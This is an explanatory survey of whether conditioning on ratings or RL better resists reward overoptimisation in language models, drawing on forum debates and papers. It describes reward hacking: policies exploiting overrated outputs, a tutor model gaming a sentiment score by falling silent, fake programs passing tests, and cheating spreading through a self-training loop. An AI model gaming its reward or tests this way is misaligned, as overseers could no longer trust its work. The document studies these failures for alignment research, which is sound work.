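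Researchers have begun to use labels for variety itself. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds tokens that stand for different modes, or kinds of answer, and trains the model with RL to respond to them. *PRISM* (2026) gives the model a control for moving between kinds of correct answer, then runs RL on mathematics and coding. Its model stayed varied throughout training, while models that began from standard supervised fine-tuning collapsed. Like the reward labels that Zhong and colleagues gave their agents, these controls help RL rather than replace it.

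### When variety is worth having

Variety helps when a person or a program can look through many drafts before anyone acts on them. Suppose the bakery's owner asks for five suggestions and would love "Flour Hour" if it were on the list. A model that gives the name 20% of the time will include it at least once in 67% of such lists. The plain RL run described earlier cut the name's share to 9%, which lowers that chance to 38%. A model that always answers "Crumb" will never suggest it, although raters like the three models' output almost equally.

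In the poetry contests, people ranked the base model's poems lowest on overall preference, with a median place between tenth and eleventh out of 15, yet one of them won a contest on that measure. An editor choosing one poem from a large pile might therefore do well with the base model, but someone reading a single poem at random would usually prefer one from a trained model.

A program can sift the outputs if it has a reliable test. GX-Chen and colleagues applied their bonus to models that write molecules as text, where the goal is to find as many different promising molecules as possible in a fixed number of evaluations. On one task, the average number found rose from 6,569 to 6,834, or about 4%.

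Repetition also makes text less useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the results. Its average score on three benchmarks was 27.2% before this training. Training on questions from ordinary requests lowered the score to 26.1%, while training on questions requested five at a time with probabilities raised it to 32.7%. Variety also matters when simulating a population, because the simulation is meant to reproduce the spread of people's answers. When models played people deciding how much to give to charity, asking for several responses with probabilities brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants.

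Variety does not help when the first draft goes straight to the reader. A patient who asks how many tablets to take needs the right number every time, and varying the answer only adds a chance of error.

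## What each method does when the rating is wrong

Steiner's second argument was that a conditioned model exploits raters less than an RL policy does. The danger is overoptimisation, or raising a measured rating past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Conditioning gives some protection when a user asks for moderately high ratings, but less as the request becomes more extreme. The best-known experiment comparing RL with selection also found less difference than Steiner's argument suggests.

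### Keeping or breaking a correlation

In the discussion under Buck's post, davidad set out the case against RL in four steps:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, raters approve of an impressive but made-up argument more than of "I don't know".
2. In ordinary text, the features that raters look for tend to go with the ones they care about. Text that looks well reasoned is more likely to be coherent and to agree with other sources, and next-token training preserves some of this correlation.
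3. RL pushes on the features that win approval, which breaks the correlation.
4. Filtering finished outputs keeps the correlation, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the qualities raters thought they were selecting.

The fourth step also applies to conditioning, because a perfectly trained conditioned model generates the outputs that would remain after filtering for the same rating. Buck accepted the first two steps and was unsure about the others.

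Erik Jenner gave a simple example of how the last two steps could be true. Let X be the rating of a text and Y its true quality. Suppose both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If someone draws 1,000 texts and keeps the one with the highest X, its X will average about 3.2 and its Y about 1.6. Training could instead raise the average X of all draws to 3.2. If it changes nothing else about the distribution, the average Y stays at 0.

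A KL penalty discourages that kind of shift. Moving X alone by 3.2 gives a KL divergence of about 7.0 nats, while also moving Y up by 1.6 gives only 5.3, because texts with a high rating and ordinary quality were already rarer than texts that were high on both. The exponential tilt, the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty, moves both. Jenner's bad case therefore requires either a penalty too weak to matter or training that misses its target. Jenner didn't claim to know what kind of change RLHF makes in practice. In his first reply to davidad, Buck also relied on the fact that the tilt only reweights the base model's answers, so he saw no general reason for it to do worse than best-of-n.

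The three-component model that Sam Marks worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas is a case in which training can't reach the tilt. Component A tries to be true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. With weights $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ that add up to one, the truth and persuasiveness of an output are

$$T = w_A A + w_B B, \qquad P = w_A A + w_C C.$$

A, B and C vary from sample to sample along bell curves with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. Raters can measure only $P$. Conditioning on a persuasiveness of $p$ gives an average truth score of

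$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = w_A\mu_A + w_B\mu_B + \frac{p - w_A\mu_A - w_C\mu_C}{1 + (w_C\sigma_C / w_A\sigma_A)^2},$$

which rises with $p$. RL changes the weights instead, and earns the most by giving all the weight to whichever of A and C is more persuasive on average. Suppose the weights start out equal, the standard deviations are all 1, and the means are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

| Policy | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
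|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Conditioned on a persuasiveness of 2 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| RL, with all the weight on C | 2.00 | 0 |

The result is different if A is the more persuasive component. If A's mean is 3, RL gives A all the weight and scores 3 on both truth and persuasiveness, while conditioning on a persuasiveness of 3 gives a truth score of only 2. Filtering can also require too many samples to be practical. In the original example, about one sample in 59 is at least as persuasive as the average RL output. If C's mean were 4, only one in 2.7 million would be.

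Christiano objected that the gap comes from a limit built into the example. In the example, changing the model's weights can't make it both more truthful and more persuasive, but conditioning can get both by drawing many samples and keeping the best. He was wary of modelling a network this way because it directly implies that fine-tuning trades truth for persuasion. Marks didn't rely much on the example either. He doubted that it described the overoptimisation people see in RLHF, since best-of-n overoptimises in practice but not in the example.

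### One badly overrated sentence

Lawrence Chan, who comments as LawrenceC, agreed with Buck as long as the reward has no huge upward errors. In Chan's example of such an error, a base model can generate a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model scores at 100,000. If all the sentences start out equally likely, conditioning on a reward above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal sentences and the adversarial one, which comes up about once in 10,000 draws. Chan thought it would be very hard, and maybe impossible, to set a KL penalty so that RL improved the normal output without making the model repeat the adversarial sentence over and over.

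Under the tilt formula, the tilted policy still generates the bad sentence about half the time when $\beta$ is 7,200. At that value, the penalty has already removed almost all the benefit of optimising, because a normal sentence rated 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one rated 0. Reducing the bad sentence to one draw in 10,000 requires a $\beta$ of about 21,700, which shrinks this advantage to 0.5%.

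Conditioning succeeds here largely because it ignores how far above 99 a score is. A developer could get the same protection in RL by capping every reward at 100, which would make the adversarial sentence just one more highly rated sentence. Conditioning also fails if the user requests a reward above 100, because it then returns the adversarial sentence every time. Best-of-100 returns that sentence about once in 10,000 attempts, but best-of-a-million returns it 63% of the time.

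Jenner made the same point about filtering in general, arguing that strong enough selection can destroy the correlation that davidad wanted to keep. For instance, raters may prefer simple answers because they feel surer about judging them, and the simplest convincing answer may be false. davidad replied that some of the answers people approve of most should also be among the most useful, though others will be useless. If so, the result of conditioning on top approval depends on which kind the base model generates more often. Jenner came to think that RLHF looks worse than filtering, but that the difference might not matter in practice if both do badly.

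### A limit on how much harm can grow

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers shows how much protection moderate selection can give. MIRI's announcement of her paper uses the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. If a quantilizer samples from the best-rated fraction $f$ of human traders' plans, no plan can become more than $1/f$ times as likely as it was in that baseline. For any harm $c(x)$ that is never negative, the average harm therefore obeys

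$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(x)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[c(x)].$$

If one baseline plan in a million causes a crash, a plan sampled from the best-rated 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, even if every plan that causes a crash is in that 1%. Chan gives an example of this worst case, in which conditioning on the top 1% makes a one-in-a-million sentence 100 times as likely.

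Taylor's optimality theorem is about designers who don't know which harms to look for. They choose a factor $t$ and require that average harm be at most $t$ times its baseline level, whatever the harm turns out to be. Of all the policies that meet this requirement, the quantilizer with $f = 1/t$ has the highest average rating. The proof starts from the possibility that the harm comes from a single plan, which means no plan may be more than $t$ times as likely as in the baseline. Any policy that respects this cap also meets the requirement for every other kind of harm. The highest average rating under the cap comes from raising the best-rated plan's probability to its limit, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy samples from exactly the best-rated $1/t$ of the baseline, so it is the quantilizer.

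A limit on KL divergence is much weaker, because it restricts an average over all plans rather than the increase in any single plan's probability. Sampling from the top 1% has a divergence of 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could cause a crash 38% of the time, even if the baseline probability of a crash is one in a million.

The theorem also quantifies Steiner's warning about extreme requests. If one answer in ten gets an 8, asking for an 8 can make any harm at most ten times as likely. If one in a million gets a 10, asking for a 10 can make a harm up to a million times as likely. These limits assume that the model has learned the conditional distribution correctly, which is hardest for rare labels. They also apply only to a single round of selection, so conditioning methods that learn from their own new samples can lose much of this protection. If a developer trained a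 model on the top fifth of its own newest output ten times in a row, the factor could reach $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

#### Best-of-n with a flawed reward model

Best-of-n has a similar cap, since it can't make any text more than $n$ times as likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how this affects true quality. They compare best-of-n with a good policy $\pi^*$ and show that its average true reward falls short by at most a constant times

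$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the top of the reward scale, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. $C$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_0$ over answers from the good policy $\pi^*$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model, so it is large when the base model rarely generates such answers. The first term shrinks with more samples because they are more likely to include a good answer, but the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n loses roughly this much.

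Their remedy is a penalty that grows faster than KL when a few answers become far more likely. The ideal policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight now rises in a straight line with its score and not exponentially. In Chan's example, with $\beta$ at 10, this policy generates the bad sentence 1% of the time, and its other sentences have an average rating of 85. A tilt that held the bad sentence to 1% would leave the average for the others at about 50, where it started.

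Huang and colleagues approximate this policy by drawing samples and rejecting some at random. They prove that drawing more samples can't lower the method's true reward below a fixed bound. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, but their method's accuracy did not fall. Developers who worry about faulty ratings can therefore change the penalty as well as the training method.

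### Measurements of overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements, from a comparison of RL with best-of-n at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold reward model.

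The gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \ln d).$$

The constants depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave higher peaks. The first formula peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level when $d$ is twice that, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

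RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimised. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had similar gold rewards, though RL's was somewhat lower at first and reached a higher peak.

That comparison is the closest thing to a test of davidad's third and fourth steps, and it doesn't show RL breaking the correlation much more than selection does. The test was demanding for RL because most of the runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score for a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The researchers caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

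The experiment can't show the effect of mistakes that people make, such as approving of a confident fabrication, because it treats the gold reward model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge leaving out this source of overoptimisation. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

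Making the policy larger had little effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though it gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because, in the Bayesian view of Korbak and colleagues, a larger model gives a better prior while the evidence from the reward model stays the same.

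Gao and colleagues left decision transformers for future work. They suggested asking such a model for each proxy score in turn and measuring the gold reward of its output. That experiment would test Steiner's claim directly, and it could be added to any of the small-model comparisons between labels and RL.

Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for RL also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Rating-conditioning also trains a model directly on judged text, so it isn't necessarily safe just because it doesn't need a reward model.

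#### How far a given amount of data can take you

A developer can optimise harder if the reward model has learned from more comparisons, but only slightly harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

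$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats to the useful KL divergence.

To test this, they treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its judgements, then applied each proxy to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. The best true reward each proxy reached rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a straight line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

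Best-of-n and the exponential tilt gave almost the same fit. Aouad and colleagues calculated the tilt by reweighting existing responses, not by training a policy with RL. Their results suggest that ideal selection and ideal penalised RL respond to limited data in much the same way. Any large difference between conditioning and RL would have to come from training, or from asking for more extreme ratings with one method than with the other.

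### When large errors are common

Chan's example has one freak error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers ratings in which very large errors occur regularly. The reward is true quality plus an error, $U = V + X$. A quantity has a heavy tail if, like financial returns, its chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

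Suppose the base model's chance of getting a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A policy can generate texts with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases and behave like the base model the rest of the time. This raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the policy instead generates texts with rewards above a million in one of every 100,000 cases, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The text is almost always what the base model would have written, so its true quality has hardly changed. If the chance fell exponentially, as $e^{-x}$, raising the average by 10 this way would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however rare and extreme the chosen texts were.

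Conditioning has a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, much heavier than that of quality, then asking for increasingly high rewards eventually returns text of only average quality. This happens because nearly all of the few texts with enormous scores have enormous errors. When errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, stronger optimisation raises true quality without limit under either method. This supports Buck's reply to davidad that the comparison depends on how ratings and true quality vary together.

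Whether the rating error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In an example adapted from the paper, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Ratings are exact except for texts with a quality between −1 and 1, whose ratings have a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Almost all the extremely high ratings then belong to these middling texts, so conditioning on such ratings mostly produces middling texts instead of excellent ones.

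Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in real reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for token sequences with very high scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of cases would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the rating errors there depended on quality.

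Limiting the reward prevents this failure, and so does sorting answers into a few labelled levels, but both can discard information that matters. If a trading system's reward has a floor, bankruptcy and a poor week can receive the same reward, so training doesn't teach the system that bankruptcy is worse. A model trained on five levels of profit has the same problem, because both outcomes can fall in the lowest level.

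### When the base model itself is wrong

Quantilizers and KL penalties both treat the base model as the standard of normal behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is a poor standard in new situations. A model that imitates careful people can't predict with certainty how they would act in circumstances unlike its training data, so it must assign some probability to actions they would never take. RL can then make those actions much more likely.

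The proof is for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such pattern is to act like a careful person until some new event happens, and then follow a simple plan for getting reward. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives this pattern about a millionth of the weight it gives to ordinary behaviour. An RL policy can then follow the plan for any length of time with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More training data does little to help, because it can't rule out a switch triggered by an event that hasn't happened yet.

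Cohen and colleagues showed part of this in a small experiment. They used PPO to train a policy that plays a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model, generated the student's lines and served as the base model. The teacher's reward was higher when a sentiment-scoring program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers limited the KL divergence for a whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

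With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Shorter replies also allowed more replies within the conversation's 256-token limit. The teacher used most of its KL allowance at the start, and once both sides were silent, the base model was already likely to stay silent. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in about 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat policy's in about 89%.

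A policy limited to 10 nats of KL divergence from the base model could in principle always behave in a way that appears in only one in 22,000 of the base model's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you". They think the base model made this simple, odd behaviour too likely, and RL found it. They also advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token, because the silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations.

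Conditioning the same base model could have the same problem. A quantilizer limits the probability of harm to a multiple of the base model's probability of doing harm, and the base model may be far more likely to do harm than a careful person. Suppose people would fall silent in one conversation in a million, but the base model does so in one in a thousand. Sampling from the best-rated 1% can make an output up to 100 times as likely, so it could produce silence in 10% of conversations.

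Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the standard. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person's behavior, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is in the set, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. When they wrote, nobody knew how to build a practical version, and their experiment did not include one.

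### Reward hacking in current models

Recent experiments on large models show that RL can produce reward hacking, but they don't show whether conditioning on ratings would produce less of it. Neither Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 nor DeepSeek-AI's account of its agents includes a rating-conditioned model trained on the same tasks.

The ever-shorter answers of Luo and colleagues' model suggest that conditioning can do something similar when a model learns from its own fresh attempts.

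Conditioning can also favour hacks without any such loop. Suppose a coding model writes a correct program for an easy task 19% of the time and a fake that passes the tests 1% of the time. If a user asks for programs that pass, 5% will be fakes. On a hard task, the model might write a correct program only 0.1% of the time but still write a passing fake 1% of the time. Then 91% of the passing programs will be fakes, even if the model has learned the conditional distribution perfectly. A useful experiment would train one copy of a model with RL and another on labelled attempts, bring both to the same pass rate on tasks of varying difficulty, and have people check how many of the passing programs work.

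## Getting better than the rated data

On the difficult coding task in the last example, the model wrote a correct program once in a thousand attempts. A rating-conditioned model learns what each rating means only from examples, so someone has to find a few correct programs before the model can learn to write them on request. This is the main limit on the usefulness of conditioning. Developers can get past this limit by letting the model make new attempts, rating them and training again, but that loop is much like RL.

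### The cost of good examples

If a model gives a good answer with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average to get one. The chance of getting at least one in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. Collecting a hundred good answers takes about 100,000. Long tasks usually take more attempts, because the model has to get every step right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts and a twenty-step task about once in a million.

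Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally in *Decision Transformer* how much the number of good examples matters. An agent had to pick up a key in one room to get through a door two rooms later. The training data came from agents that moved at random, which succeeded 3.1% of the time.

| Training data | Likely number of successes in it | Asked for success | Trained on successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
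| 1,000 random attempts | 31 | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 random attempts | 310 | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Having ten times as many successes made a large difference, but labelling the failures instead of deleting them made almost no difference. The labels did help on Atari games, where data was scarce. On Breakout, the conditioned model scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, compared with 28.5 for a model that imitated only the best tenth of the data and 138.9 for one that imitated all of it.

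RL has the same difficulty at the start. With a success rate of 0.001 and groups of eight attempts, more than 99% of GRPO's groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never answers correctly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that training on a limited number of samples can also make the model stop giving good answers it used to give. A language model gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit is how many attempts a developer can run.

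### Asking for more than the data contains

A user can also ask for a higher rating than any in the data. Chen and colleagues asked their models for a wide range of returns and measured what they got. The requested and actual returns were closely correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong and two simulated walking tasks. On a few Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could beat the best attempt in its data when asked for a higher return.

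In Seaquest, the model improved only from very weak play to slightly less weak play, averaging 2.5 on the scale where a professional gamer scores 100. Training doesn't specify what a model should do when asked for a return it has never seen. It might continue a trend in the data, repeat the best behaviour it learned or do something useless, and the only way to find out is to test it. When Hu and colleagues asked their Nvidia model for a score of 5.0, far above the scores of most of its training answers, its answers improved, but that doesn't show they would have scored 5.0.

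A model can sometimes beat every example by combining parts of several. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with random walks on a small network of points. In a simple case, one walk goes quickly from A to B and then wanders, while another starts at C, passes through B and goes straight to the goal. A model given the best possible return as its target at each point can follow the first walk from A to B and the second from B to the goal. It can do this without an example of the whole route, as long as it has good examples of each part.

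### Raising the target in steps

The more dependable remedy is to make new data. The online decision transformer, published in 2022, begins as an ordinary decision transformer trained on a fixed set of attempts and then works in a loop:

1. The model is given a high target return and attempts the task.
2. The environment supplies the return that the attempt actually earned.
3. The attempt goes into a store of past attempts, labelled with its actual return, whatever the target was.
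4. The model trains on samples from the store, and the next target can be higher.

The ratings in the second step are essential. A commenter on Sam Marks's post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022) pointed out that a model gains nothing on average by training on its own unselected output, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = 0.$$

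The changes that make each sample likelier cancel out. Any improvement has to come from the environment or the rater.

Marks considered three ways to set the target rating. With a fixed rating that people would be happy with, the system stops improving once it is good enough. The exponential tilt strongly favors very high ratings, even when they are rare in the data, which made Marks nervous. He preferred aiming at the 95th percentile of the ratings seen so far, which makes the system a quantilizer whose baseline keeps rising.

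If the model learns perfectly and each round of this loop replaces all the old data, asking for the top 5% in the first round returns the best 1 in 20 of the original attempts. The second round returns the top 5% of those, or the best 1 in 400, and the third returns the best 1 in 8,000. Plain sampling would take about 8,000 tries to produce one attempt that good. The loop might reach that level with three rounds of a thousand attempts each, and the model would then produce such attempts on request.

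A perfect imitator could only select from what the original model could already do. Anything beyond that has to come from imperfect imitation or from randomness that the developer adds. The online decision transformer adds randomness by keeping its choices from becoming too predictable. Marks argued that the imperfections that help a system find better strategies also move it away from the human behaviour that made it seem safe.

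#### How fast a bad strategy spreads

Marks defends the loop partly because it starts from human data. People who never knock over vases leave no examples of it, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to do it, even if knocking one over doesn't lower the rating. The model is also fairly competent before it first acts, which makes early accidents less likely. New behaviour should then spread gradually, giving people time to notice a bad strategy and rate it down. Developers could slow this spread further by always keeping some human attempts in the data, perhaps half.

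In the comments, Marks gave an example of how cheating would spread gradually. A model has a store of 10,000 attempts and aims for the top 5%, or 500 attempts. By chance it finds a way to cheat that earns a huge rating. A model that learned to cheat every time would badly mispredict the other 499 attempts in the top 5%, so training should make cheating only slightly more likely.

That is right for the first round, but growth is fast afterwards. The table's figures hold if the model imitates perfectly, cheating always earns a top rating, and new attempts replace either all or half of the store each round.

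| Round of new attempts | Cheating rate afterwards, whole store replaced | Cheating rate afterwards, half the store stays human |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat just discovered | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| First | 4% | 2% |
| Second | 80% | 20% |
| Third | 100% | 100% |

Keeping the human data is of limited help because human attempts soon drop out of the top 5%. The developer does get some warning, since the first full round would contain about 20 cheating attempts among 10,000, and the second about 400. To catch the problem, someone would have to look closely at the highest-rated attempts and recognise what is wrong with them.

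Another commenter doubted that even the first round would be slow, because a capable model learns how its environment works and may need only one example to change its plans. A mouse that knows a maze can likewise go straight to a new location after finding food there once. The commenter also argued that a single score of 10,000 among scores near 100 would change the model's idea of a top-5% score. Marks replied that the program calculates the target from the stored ratings, so the model's guess doesn't matter, and that the model learns to imitate attempts with a given rating rather than to earn that rating. This answers the point about the target, but how much a large network generalises from one striking example still has to be measured. Marks proposed testing this with the Atari game Qbert, which has a bug that gives unlimited points.

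Marks listed several other weaknesses. A model may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its data, and a bad policy may be only a small change away from a good one. If the loop runs long enough, cheating and deception can become normal and highly rated. The method also needs tasks that people can demonstrate safely, even if badly, which may rule out jobs such as running a power grid.

Steiner recommended Marks's post but thought the highest-scoring policies would still be dangerous. After three rounds, the model is indeed producing outputs rated in the top 1 in 8,000, including any that exploit the rater. The loop still has an advantage over asking for an extreme rating at the outset, because developers can inspect each stage and stop.

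### What still separates the loop from RL

A simpler loop does without labels. It draws several answers, keeps the best, fine-tunes on it and repeats. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, tested this on LLaMA-7B, with 16 answers per prompt and a KL penalty. With $\tilde p$ for the distribution of kept answers and $p_0$ for the starting model, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, p_\theta) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

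The first term is next-token training on the kept answers. The second is the same kind of penalty as Quark's.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model, this loop reached a higher reward on new prompts than PPO, and GPT-4 rated the two about equally in a test of overall quality. The loop was also much more stable: across 100 training runs with varied settings, reward rose in 85.4% of its runs and only 15.0% of PPO's. A PPO set-up that fails that often is a weak baseline, so this comparison is better evidence that the loop is easy to run than that it is the stronger method. Mukobi and colleagues say the loop takes longer to train than PPO.

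All these methods can use fresh attempts and the same ratings. They differ in what they do with failures.

| Method | What happens to a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| Online rating-conditioning | The model learns it under a low label |
| Repeated best-of-n fine-tuning | The developer discards it |
| RL with GRPO | Training makes it less likely |

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show why this can matter. They built an artificial language with rules for replacing a string of letters with a single letter, and trained a small model from scratch on single replacements. The model then had to reduce a long string to a target letter in at most 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time uses too many tokens on the harder strings, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can turn "bae" straight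 into "a". The reward depended on the final letter and the format, so a false shortcut could also earn it. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step.

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on the model's own successful attempts, improved faster than GRPO at first and then levelled off. GRPO overtook it and was still improving at the end, with the largest lead on the hardest strings. Both methods found valid shortcuts, but rejection fine-tuning learned many more false ones.

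The reason is that a successful attempt can contain a bad step. Suppose four attempts out of eight succeed, and a false shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains on the four successes, so half of its examples teach the shortcut. For a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, where the shortcut appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures, GRPO's push on it is proportional to

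$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Here that is 0.50 − 0.75, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues did not test rating labels, but a model perfectly trained to condition on them would share the weakness of rejection fine-tuning. It would learn that the shortcut appears in half of all successes and would use it half the time when asked for a success. The failures might help it tell good steps from bad, but they wouldn't change what it should do under the high label. The ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty would also keep that share. GRPO's advantage therefore comes from how training changes the network, since making failed attempts less likely also weakens the same false step in other attempts.

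Gokul Swamy and colleagues offer a more general explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices and the policy then learns from the reward model. The extra step can't add any information about what people want, so they ask why it helps. They favour the explanation that judging is often simpler than producing, as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. A modest amount of data is enough to learn a simple judge, and RL then has to consider only the policies that some simple judge would rank best. Conditioning on a fixed set of rated text gets little of this benefit. A loop that rates fresh attempts with the same reward model should get much more, so the argument supports online over offline training more than it supports RL over conditioning on ratings.

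### Does RL add abilities?

If RL only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, a developer could collect those successes, label them and get similar results from conditioning. But if RL creates abilities the base model lacks, there may be no successes to collect. Researchers usually test which is true with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

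Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL on checkable mathematics problems. The RL versions did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for coding and for problems with pictures, where RL started from instruction-tuned models.

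A small example shows how a model can get better on average and still solve fewer problems.

| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% of the time | 1% of the time | 25.5% | 96% |
| After RL | always | never | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues saw this happen during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

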